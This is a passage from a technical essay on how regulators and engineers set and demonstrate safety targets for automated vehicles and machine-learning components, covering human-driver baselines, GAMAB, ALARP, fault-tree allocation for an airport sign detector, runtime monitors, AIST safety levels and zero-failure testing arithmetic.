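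Scanlon and colleagues found that people driving the same mix of places and hours as Waymo's taxis would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Adjusting the human benchmark for place and hour is right for estimating how many crashes the taxis prevent, but it also holds the taxis to a more lenient standard at two in the morning, when more of the people on the road are drunk or exhausted. A regulator who wants a standard of good driving might reasonably refuse to relax it at night.

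Some of the injury reduction comes from empty cars. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 involved an empty taxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that, in one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. A city counting casualties can treat this part of the reduction as a real benefit, but it doesn't make passengers any safer.

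A safety margin over human drivers, however large, applies only to the system measured. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show much about their rate of fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only about one over the distance Waymo covered. Autonomous Vehicle International likewise describes fatal crashes as too rare for a direct comparison.

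Critics think the human baseline is too easy. Streetsblog USA (2026), reporting the insurance institute's results, called the bar that human drivers set "way too low". The usual reply is that a system that beats the average driver still prevents injuries when it takes over that driver's trips. But this makes beating the average a minimum for deployment, and a regulator could still demand more. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It does not treat the reduction as proof that they are.

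### Comparison with existing technology

French railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. To apply the rule, someone has to calculate how safe the existing system is.

The French Ministry for Ecological Transition did this for motorways, national roads and urban buses in *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022). Its analysts selected the injury crashes that involved the relevant vehicles or roads, counted everyone killed, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and divided the total by the distance travelled. The ministry checked the motorway figure against data from the toll companies, whose roads had 973 fatal crashes in 627.8 billion vehicle-kilometres from 2012 to 2018, or 1.55 per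 billion. The police data gave 1.03 per billion, partly because they cover a wider set of roads.

| Vehicles and roads | Period | Deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, motorways and similar roads | 2012–2018 | 1.15 |
| All vehicles, national roads | 2012–2018 | 5.71 |
| Buses and coaches in built-up areas, without the Paris region | 2012–2019 | 39.6 |
| The same buses and coaches, latest three years | 2017–2019 | 25.9 |
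| Buses and coaches, average of 30 urban areas including Paris | 2012–2019 | 29.2 |

The bus rate is about 34 times the motorway rate, but this is a poor measure of how safe it is to take the bus, because buses drive among pedestrians and carry many people. If a bus carries 20 passengers on average, its rate is about 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The figure for national roads, with 1.5 people in each vehicle, is nearly 4, so changing the unit reverses the order. Converting to hours narrows the gap between buses and motorways. At assumed average speeds of 15 km/h for buses and 110 km/h on motorways, the average for the 30 urban areas is 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the motorway rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which reduces a 25-fold gap to a factor of about three and a half. The ministry declined to publish hourly rates because it lacked reliable speeds.

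On the toll motorways, light and heavy vehicles had almost identical fatal crash rates over the seven years, at 1.550 and 1.546 per billion kilometres. But the yearly rate for heavy vehicles ranged from 0.70 to 2.19 because there were few crashes. The differences between urban areas were much wider. Six of the 30 had no deaths involving buses in eight years, while the worst had 106 deaths per billion kilometres, more than three and a half times the average. The ministry found no obvious link between these rates and population density.

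It provisionally chose the average of the 30 areas as a national reference. An automated bus network covering 10 million kilometres a year could then cause 0.29 deaths a year, or about one every three and a half years. A national average is probably fairer than a limit of zero for towns with no bus deaths, although their residents might object that it would make their streets more dangerous. Eight years without a death can be luck, since a network that covers 5 million kilometres a year at exactly the average rate has about a 31% chance of such a record.

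The choice of period is harder to defend. Using only the latest three years would give a bus limit about a third lower than using all eight. The ministry acknowledges that long averages hide improvement. But recorded bus mileage rose more than 2.5-fold between 2017 and 2019, which may reflect better reporting more than extra driving. If so, part of the apparent fall in the death rate is an artefact of the reporting change.

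The word "globally" also allows a new system to pass when it increases the risk to one group. Suppose the existing buses kill 0.20 pedestrians and 0.09 passengers a year, and automated ones would kill 0.26 pedestrians and 0.02 passengers. The total falls slightly, so the new system passes, even though pedestrians are worse off and never chose to ride. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the new system to be at least as safe for each group, but this would mean rejecting some systems that would save lives overall.

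Positive risk balance, a closely related rule for automated driving that a German government ethics commission adopted in 2017, requires the new technology to reduce harm compared with human driving. Whether a system meets the rule can depend on whether harm is measured per mile or in total. If an automated car crashes 20% less often per mile, a 25% increase in driving cancels the benefit. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. A taxi that drives empty between customers adds miles without replacing anyone's trip.

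A positive balance can also be too easy to achieve. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a warning about a very small risk that previously had none. Even a warning that often fails to sound is arguably better than no warning, so a poorly engineered one could meet the numerical target. They would therefore also require the developer to remove faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

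Both rules need something to compare with. General-purpose AI models perform so many tasks that they have no obvious predecessor, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage their risks. For such systems, somebody may have to set a limit directly.

### Limits on each person's risk

Minimum endogenous mortality offers a limit that needs no predecessor. It starts from the death rate of the group least likely to die, which in rich countries is children between about 5 and 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 used a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or one death in 5,000. A new technical system should not add noticeably to it, and the standard's authors took 5% as the allowance:

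2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The rule would therefore allow someone who spends 500 hours a year in an automated vehicle a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. According to Kläs and colleagues, the target values in existing safety standards were derived from this rule.

The limit's starting point looks natural, but the 5% is a judgement, roughly equivalent to assuming that each person is exposed to 20 such systems. Child mortality has also fallen since the committee chose its figure, so a fresh calculation would give a tighter limit. The rule can also keep a more dangerous system in use. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or roughly 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per person, which is 12 times the limit. Automated cars that eliminated three-quarters of those deaths would still carry three times the limit, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have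 to ban them and leave human drivers on the road.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it is meant for risks that a technology adds, such as those from delivery robots on pavements where nothing drove before. When a technology replaces another, comparing the risks of the two makes more sense. A limit on individual risk is still useful in that case, because averages can hide people with very high exposure. For example, a night-shift worker who crosses a robotaxi depot every day may face many times the risk of the average resident.

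### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires companies to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In guidance from 2001, the regulator HSE added two rough boundaries. It treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable in normal circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between these boundaries, the company has to show that further measures would take too much money, time or trouble for what they achieve.

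Suppose a second sensor for a fleet of automated buses costs £400,000 and would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the fleet's life. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, so the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to fit it, since a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. If the sensor cost £4 million, or 20 times the benefit, the company could decline to fit it.

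The answer depends on which measures are available and what they cost, which is an obvious weakness. Two companies with the same product can therefore reach different levels of risk, and neither knows in advance what level a court will accept. For valves and relays, established good practice settles most arguments. Developers of trained models have less of it to rely on, and they can nearly always collect more data or train a larger model. Each extra round of training may cost more and remove fewer errors than the last, so the developer has to estimate the improvement before paying for it.

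The advantage of ALARP is that a company cannot stop reducing risk just because it has reached the permitted number. If a £500 change would halve the failure rate of a system that already meets the target, the company has to make it. This is why Kläs and colleagues keep ALARP alongside a numerical target in their structure for a safety case. The target rules out systems that are too dangerous, no matter how much it would cost to improve them, and ALARP covers the cheap improvements that the target would let a developer ignore.

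### Weighing one error against another

Many machine learning components output a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Decision theory has a formula for this threshold if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the cases the model scores at 10% turn out to be positive.

Let p be the probability that a patient has a melanoma, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

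p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which means p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed melanoma is 75 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for referring a patient is a melanoma probability of 1/76, or about 1.3%. The software should refer a patient even when the mole is almost 99% likely to be harmless.

The formula finds the setting that does the least harm for a given model, but that may still be too much harm. To set an acceptance criterion, someone has to compare the total with an alternative. In the invented melanoma example, the software missed 20 cancers and raised 4,990 false alarms at the low cut-off. If each missed cancer counts as 75 false alarms, the total is 20 × 75 + 4,990 = 6,490. A dermatologist who found 85% of the melanomas and wrongly referred 10% of the harmless moles would score 30 × 75 + 9,980 = 12,230. On these figures the software is better, whatever weight a missed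 cancer is given, because it makes fewer mistakes of both types.

A total of all losses doesn't show who bears them. Lending is a clear example. A bank loses $4,500 when a borrower defaults and forgoes $500 of profit when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 500 ÷ (500 + 4,500), or 10%. If a wrongly refused applicant also loses $1,000, perhaps because they cannot buy a van for work, including that loss raises the threshold to 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 4,500), or 25%. The bank still refuses applicants with a 10% to 25% chance of default, even though lending to them would reduce the expected combined loss to the bank and applicants.

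Even when everyone agrees on the costs of errors, the errors can fall mostly on one group. For example, a bank might have two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a default rate of 12%. It has little information about group A, so its model predicts a 12% risk of default for every member. It has detailed records for group B, and the model predicts a 2.5% risk for 800 people and a 50% risk for the other 200. Both sets of predictions are calibrated. If the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, it refuses all of group A, including 880 people who would have repaid. In group B it refuses 200 people, of whom 100 would have repaid. Reliable borrowers in group A are almost nine times as likely to be refused as those in group B, although both groups have the same default rate and face the same threshold.

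A bank can respond by collecting better information about group A, which improves the decisions without changing the threshold. A regulator can require separate error rates for each group, or cap the share of good applicants a lender may refuse. These remedies involve judgements about fairness that the formula leaves out. The formula is still useful in practice, because a developer who states C_FP and C_FN gives other people a specific value judgement to dispute.

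### What the public will accept

The French ministry expects people to tolerate less risk from automated transport than from conventional vehicles. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, similarly complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many thousands of deaths.

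Surveys support a weaker version of this. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven vehicles and others judged self-driving ones, so nobody compared the two directly. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve relating the frequency of the risk to the share of people who accepted it. They then compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted, and concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads.

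Being four to five times as safe means reducing risk by 75% to 80%. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard, but the 68% reduction in reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found would not. Someone must therefore choose which outcome to count before applying the survey's standard.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) investigated the reasons for such demands in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. It found that people distrust algorithms and tend to think they drive better than average. The second belief makes a high demand logical from the respondent's point of view, since someone who thinks they crash half as often as the average driver would expect no safety benefit from a car that is 40% safer than average. But most people cannot be much better than the typical driver, so a regulator who based the criterion on people's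 estimates of their own driving would build a widespread mistake into it.

Strict demands can also lead to more deaths in the years before a system meets them. Suppose that human drivers would kill 4,000 people a year on the trips that automated cars could take over. Suppose also that cars that halve the risk are ready now, and cars that cut it by 80% will be ready in five years. Waiting for the better cars would mean 10,000 more deaths. The better cars would then save an extra 1,200 lives a year, so even if the early cars never improved, it would take more than eight years to make up for those deaths. This argument is weaker if a bad early crash would turn the public against the technology, as has happened. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

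People's answers about whether they would accept a risk or ride in a car help predict their reactions and estimate demand. They are a poorer guide to what a regulator should permit, because the car also puts pedestrians at risk, and they can't opt out as passengers can.

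## Deriving a component's target from the system's target

An acceptance criterion applies to a whole car, aircraft or plant, so a developer cannot test a sign detector against it directly. Engineers derive the component's target by top-down allocation. They list the hazards, work out which failures lead to each one, give every component a share of the permitted failure rate, and turn the model's share into something they can measure on test data. This is routine for hardware, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found little work that systematically derives a trained model's safety requirements from the system's. Developers can follow two methods from the University of York, SACE for autonomous systems and AMLAS for their machine learning components, but neither includes detailed instructions for this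 step.

### From the hazard to a share of the budget

Pai's airport warning system is one of the few fully worked examples. Its neural network detects no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The hazards are entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, and rolling onto a surface not meant for aircraft. An alert failure is classified as minor, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

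The next step is a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert. It can be caused by the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures, or the braking controller, which malfunctions if the sign detector gives it a wrong answer. The system is a single chain without a backup, so any one of these failures is enough, and all of them together have to stay within the limit.

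The detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the whole system's budget of about 4 × 10⁻³ for an average four-hour flight. The tree does not require this split, since engineers divide the budget by rules of thumb and could give the detector more if the hardware needed less. The engineers then halved the detector's share because an aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight. The result is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but after the halving it is in effect a limit for each sign.

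### From the share to a miss rate per image

The detector processes several images of each sign. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum of 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. If the camera has to pick up the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for taking images. Pai uses 12 images per approach, which would fit into that time at about ten images a second. Post-processing confirms a sign if the model has found it in at least six of the 12 images, consecutive or not.

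The system therefore overlooks a sign when the model misses it in seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability:

P(sign overlooked) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, that of exactly eight is 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The total would reach the limit at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which means a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set.

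A test gives only an estimate of the miss rate, so the developer also needs enough images. Pai wants the measured rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 0.1% chance that it is not. A general bound called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

This bound holds for any distribution and is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples. But the samples must be independent, and 12 frames of the same sign in the same light are not. To meet this requirement, a developer needs closer to 26,400 separate approaches to a sign.

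The numbers depend on the confirmation rule as well as on the model. If five images were enough to confirm a sign, the model could miss about 17% of images, but if seven were needed, it could miss only about 8%. Requiring fewer images lets through more false alarms. Pai leaves these out of the calculation by assuming that nothing in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The numbers also depend on the formula. An earlier study of the same system used a Poisson approximation and calculated a miss rate of 0.19 with a five-image rule. Under the binomial formula, that miss rate and rule would leave about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs undetected, twice the limit.

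The size of the detector's budget, however, has little effect on the permitted miss rate. If the engineers made the budget ten times larger, the permitted miss rate would rise only from 12% to 18%. If they made it a hundred times smaller, perhaps because the system now braked on its own, the model could still miss about 6% of images. It is suspicious that a model wrong on one image in 16 could satisfy a limit of two in a million. The calculation allows this because it assumes that the images are independent.

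### When the images fail together

If the model instead either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that it overlooks one sign in ten. This is 500 times the limit, even though the model's test score is the same.

Real errors will fall somewhere in between, but even slight clustering can put the system far over its limit. Suppose that on one approach in 100 the sun is low behind the sign and the model misses 70% of the images, while on all other approaches it misses 9.4%. The average is still 10%, but the system overlooks the sign on 88% of the low-sun approaches. Overall it overlooks about 0.9% of signs, 44 times the limit. Even if the model never made a mistake in other light, low-sun approaches would have to be rarer than about one in 4,400 to meet the limit. A model that misses 5% of images, all on the same few approaches, is therefore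 far more dangerous here than one that misses 10% at random. This illustrates a point that Shahbeigi and Hawkins take from earlier research, that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation.

Pai concedes that the frames are not independent but defends assuming that they are, because the assumption is used only to write the requirements. When checking the finished component, the developer must use realistic image sequences and can no longer rely on the binomial formula. They must show that the component as a whole overlooks fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Pai adds that random errors lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst, a model that is consistently wrong, so requirements derived from random errors are the minimum the component needs.

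The first argument is sound, but it relies entirely on the later test. A component that passes on realistic sequences meets its share of the target however its errors cluster, but showing this with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 approaches, even with no misses. The miss rate of 0.1 is then a design goal that helps decide whether a model is worth building into the system, not evidence that the system is safe. The second argument is weaker because clustered errors are worse than random ones, and a model can have them while meeting the requirement for single images.

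Taking more pictures of the same sign in the same glare would not help much, but using different inputs might. For duplicated machine learning components, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) recommends using at least three that differ either in their inputs, such as camera and radar, or in their model, training data and development team. It rates this design the most expensive and difficult of the five safety designs it compares.

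### Systematic errors in a fault tree

Pai also departs from standard practice by including the model in the fault tree. Under the aviation industry's recommended practice, engineers enter only random hardware failures, whereas a trained model's errors are systematic. Pai follows this practice for conventional software, leaving software errors in the braking controller and the warning system out of the tree.

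Pai justifies the exception on the grounds that a model has a failure probability under a stable operational profile. Kläs and colleagues add a practical reason. Systematic faults contribute to a system's real failure rate whether or not anyone counts them. Engineers can hope to have removed nearly all of them from conventional software, so counting them as zero does limited harm. But a trained model will almost certainly still contain some, and developers can estimate statistically how often they will cause failures.

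This seems right for the probability of a single component's failure. Whether the engineers may then combine it with others depends on the gate. Under an OR gate, adding the probabilities may overstate the true figure but never understates it, whatever the dependence between the causes. Under an AND gate, multiplying them can give too low a figure if the failures tend to occur together. Suppose the pilots are credited as a backup, and they overlook one sign in 1,000 while the detector misses one in 5,000. Multiplication gives a joint probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose that 1% of approaches take place in fog, and that half of the pilots' misses and three-quarters of the detector's occur there. In fog the pilots miss 5% of signs and the detector 1.5%, and the joint probability over all approaches is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 40 times the first answer.

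The same distinction applies within Pai's example. The detector as a whole enters the fault tree as one of several causes, any of which can produce the failure on its own, so using a systematic failure probability there is acceptable. The six-of-twelve rule is mathematically a voting gate, which is closer to an AND gate, so treating the errors as random is a mistake there.

### Sharing the target with a monitor

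Many systems have a runtime monitor, which flags outputs that are likely to be wrong so that the system can slow down, switch to a simpler method or hand over to a person. Kläs and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, therefore count a failure against the target only if it comes without a warning. In their example, a car's stop-sign detector may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most one in 500 cases.

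Let f be the model's failure rate within its operational design domain, d the share of those failures that the monitor flags, and o the probability that the car is outside the domain, which here is public streets in Germany. Nobody can test a model on everything it might meet outside, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails there:

P(failure without warning) ≤ f × (1 − o − d) + o

Setting the left side to 0.002 and solving for f gives the failure rate that the developer has to demonstrate in testing. The last column applies if one in 1,000 labels in the test data is wrong. It subtracts the label error rate from the permitted failure rate, on the assumption that every wrong label hides a real failure.

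| What the calculation takes into account | Permitted failure rate in testing | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Car outside the domain 0.05% of the time | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also a monitor that flags 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a GPS check that notices most trips abroad | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

On 100,000 test images with stop signs, at a confidence level of 99.99%, the developer in the first row must find fewer than 149 misses if the labels are perfect and fewer than 64 if they are imperfect. Label quality therefore matters more than the monitor. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, the developer could not show that any model meets the target. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label both times in only 81% of cases. Stop signs are easier to label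 than web pages, but 99.8% accuracy is still demanding for a large image collection.

An advantage of this method over the voting calculation for airport signs is that the developer doesn't have to assume the model and the monitor fail independently. Because d is the share of the model's actual failures that the monitor catches, it already reflects any tendency of the two to go wrong in the same situations. The drawback is that the developer needs model failures to test the monitor on, and a more reliable model produces fewer of them, which makes it harder to support a high value of d. In the example, the model fails on about 200 images and the monitor flags 85 of them, or 42.5%, which supports a claim of only 30% at 99.99% confidence. If a better model failed on just 20 images and the monitor flagged eight, the developer could claim about 8%.

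As with the melanoma software, somebody also has to limit false alarms, or a monitor that flagged every image would pass. They must also check that slowing down or alerting the driver prevents the accident. For detectors that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs in general, Kläs and colleagues advise using them but not counting their benefit in the calculation, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the domain. GPS position doesn't have this problem, because fleet data show how often cars cross the border.

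In one of Morikawa and Matsubara's designs, a sufficiently independent monitor takes on the full safety integrity level that the model would have had, and the engineers can then treat the model as having no safety role. This works well when conventional equipment can recognise the danger, as when a laser scanner stops a robot because someone has come too close. It doesn't work for detecting stop signs, because a conventional program that could tell when the model had missed a sign could find the signs itself.

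### Limits on dangerous outputs

Some models output a measurement, such as the distance to a person, and are always slightly wrong. For these, Morikawa and Matsubara borrow a method from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. The developer defines a range of error that is still safe and requires the output to fall within it with a probability P that satisfies

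P > 1 − L / D

where L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the safety function has to act. The specification has six performance classes, from A to F, each with its own value. A sensor in a SIL 3 function needs class E, in which at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of outputs may be dangerous. That is what the formula gives for the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and four demands an hour.

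Suppose a model's distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. To keep all but 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of them within the safe range, as class E requires, the range has to extend 5.6 standard deviations in each direction, or about 11 centimetres. For class D, whose limit is ten times looser, it would have to extend just over 10 centimetres. About one extra centimetre of clearance therefore makes dangerous errors ten times rarer, but only because of the shape of the normal curve. If one output in 10,000 is a gross error, perhaps because the model measured the distance to a reflection, the rate of dangerous outputs is 4,000 times the class E limit, and a few more centimetres of clearance will not help.

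For an ordinary sensor, physics gives engineers some reason to trust a particular distribution of errors. They have much less reason to trust one for a trained model, particularly far out in the tail, where the limit applies. Morikawa and Matsubara caution that the specification is not widely used and that each industry should discuss whether it suits machine learning. The specification is useful mainly because it makes the developer say which outputs are dangerous. The binomial method similarly requires the developer to decide what counts as a miss, but it lets the component recover from a bad image, while the specification requires each output to be safe by itself.

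### Levels in place of numbers

Instead of a failure rate, the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) uses seven AI safety levels (AISL): 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The top four correspond roughly to the safety integrity levels (SILs), and the other three subdivide uses that are not dangerous enough for any SIL. Developers choose a level based on how severe the harm could be and whether people can prevent it. The table below shows the levels for injuries.

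| Worst expected harm | People cannot prevent it | People can prevent it by oversight | A person always checks or operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, of one person or several | SIL analysis | SIL analysis | SIL analysis |
| Permanent disability | SIL analysis | 2 | 1 |
| Serious injury | SIL analysis | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
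| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"SIL analysis" means that developers first carry out a conventional assessment under IEC 61508 or a similar standard and then convert the result. If a model would end up at level 3 or 4, AIST expects them to redesign the system so that less depends on the model. Aviation practice is different. For the airport warning system, engineers took the watchful pilots into account at the start and arrived at "minor". Under AIST's table, a hazard that could kill people requires a full analysis even if a person always checks, though developers may well take the pilots into account later in that analysis.

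AIST uses levels because it does not think the quality a machine learning component provides to the rest of the system can generally be measured as a number. Developers instead work on properties they can control, such as how well the data cover the expected situations and how stable the model's outputs are when an input changes slightly. A higher safety level requires more of each. Conventional software standards similarly tie development methods to a SIL.

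Three Japanese ministries have adapted an earlier edition for oil and chemical plants. Their *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) prohibits assigning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher to a machine learning component. For example, a model might be used to find corrosion in photographs of pipes, where a mistake could cause at most a very slight injury or less than 10 million yen of direct damage. If staff confirm its results before acting on them, it gets level 0.2. If an external safety mechanism, developed under conventional standards, also monitors and corrects its output at all times, the level drops to 0.1. If the model's results were used in maintenance decisions without anyone checking them, the plant would need a SIL assessment.

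The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes allows a company whose model has a SIL 1 function to use the SIL 1 range, 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ failures per demand, as a reference when it sets a target for dangerous misjudgements. The company should expect to adjust the figure after trials, because IEC 61508 prescribes methods for software, not failure probabilities. The council also warns that meeting AISL 1 does not by itself qualify a component for use at SIL 1.

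That warning is necessary because the levels seem more quantitative than they are. AIST suggests that AISL 1 may correspond to class C of the sensor specification, which allows at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ of outputs to be dangerous. The ministries' reference range for the same level is thousands of times looser. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because one applies to a function that acts continually and the other to a function that acts perhaps once in several years. But a buyer who hears only "level 1" cannot know which figure the developer meant, or whether anyone measured either.

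Levels are most useful before there is a model to test, when a customer and a developer have to agree how much care a project needs. They can also prevent a bad design, since a ban on SIL 2 functions keeps a plant from depending too heavily on a model, however well the model scores in tests. But a level cannot replace a failure rate in a fault tree, because an engineer cannot add "0.2" to the failure rate of a relay. A team that needs to show a whole system meets a numerical criterion must still estimate how often the model fails.

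A company that sets a target for a generative AI system often has no control over the model's training. AIST's (2025) guideline for these systems is for companies that build products on other firms' models. It advises them to derive the quality goal from the product's use, to achieve that quality outside the model, and to choose models whose makers disclose suitable information.

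## How much evidence a target demands

The stricter a target is, the more testing it takes to show that a component meets it. For the airport sign detector, about 15,000 approaches without a miss would support a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation, so nobody can confirm it by testing before release. Developers can test less if they assume more, for example that two failures are independent or that a simulator is realistic, but the result then depends on those assumptions being right.

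### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below a limit p, a tester needs a test that a component exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. For any confidence level C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

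When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the tester needs roughly 3/p trials at 95% confidence, and 4.6/p at 99%. The rule also works for hourly rates, with hours of operation in place of trials.

| Limit | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
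| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (530,000 years) |

A shorter test cannot support these limits without further assumptions. To have a good chance of passing, a component has to fail much less often than the limit allows. At 95% confidence, a component with half the permitted failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74%.

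If the component fails once, the tester needs about 4.74/p trials instead of 3/p, or 47 million hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Two failures raise the requirement to 6.3/p, and ten raise it to 17/p. The tester should also decide in advance how many failures to allow, because someone who plans for none, sees one, and then continues to 4.74/p would pass a component whose failure rate equals the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

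### How researchers found the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

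They also checked whether developers could reach the required failure rate faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

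Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reported diminishing returns from debugging a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

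Their rule of thumb for failure-free testing is that if an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for t hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. Flight control software may process ten inputs a second, but a system that receives one a day can be put through years of use quickly on a test bench. If each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that such a system meets the same ten-hour requirement. This makes testing more practical for protection systems that rarely have to act, provided that the tester can generate realistic demands and tell whether each response was right.

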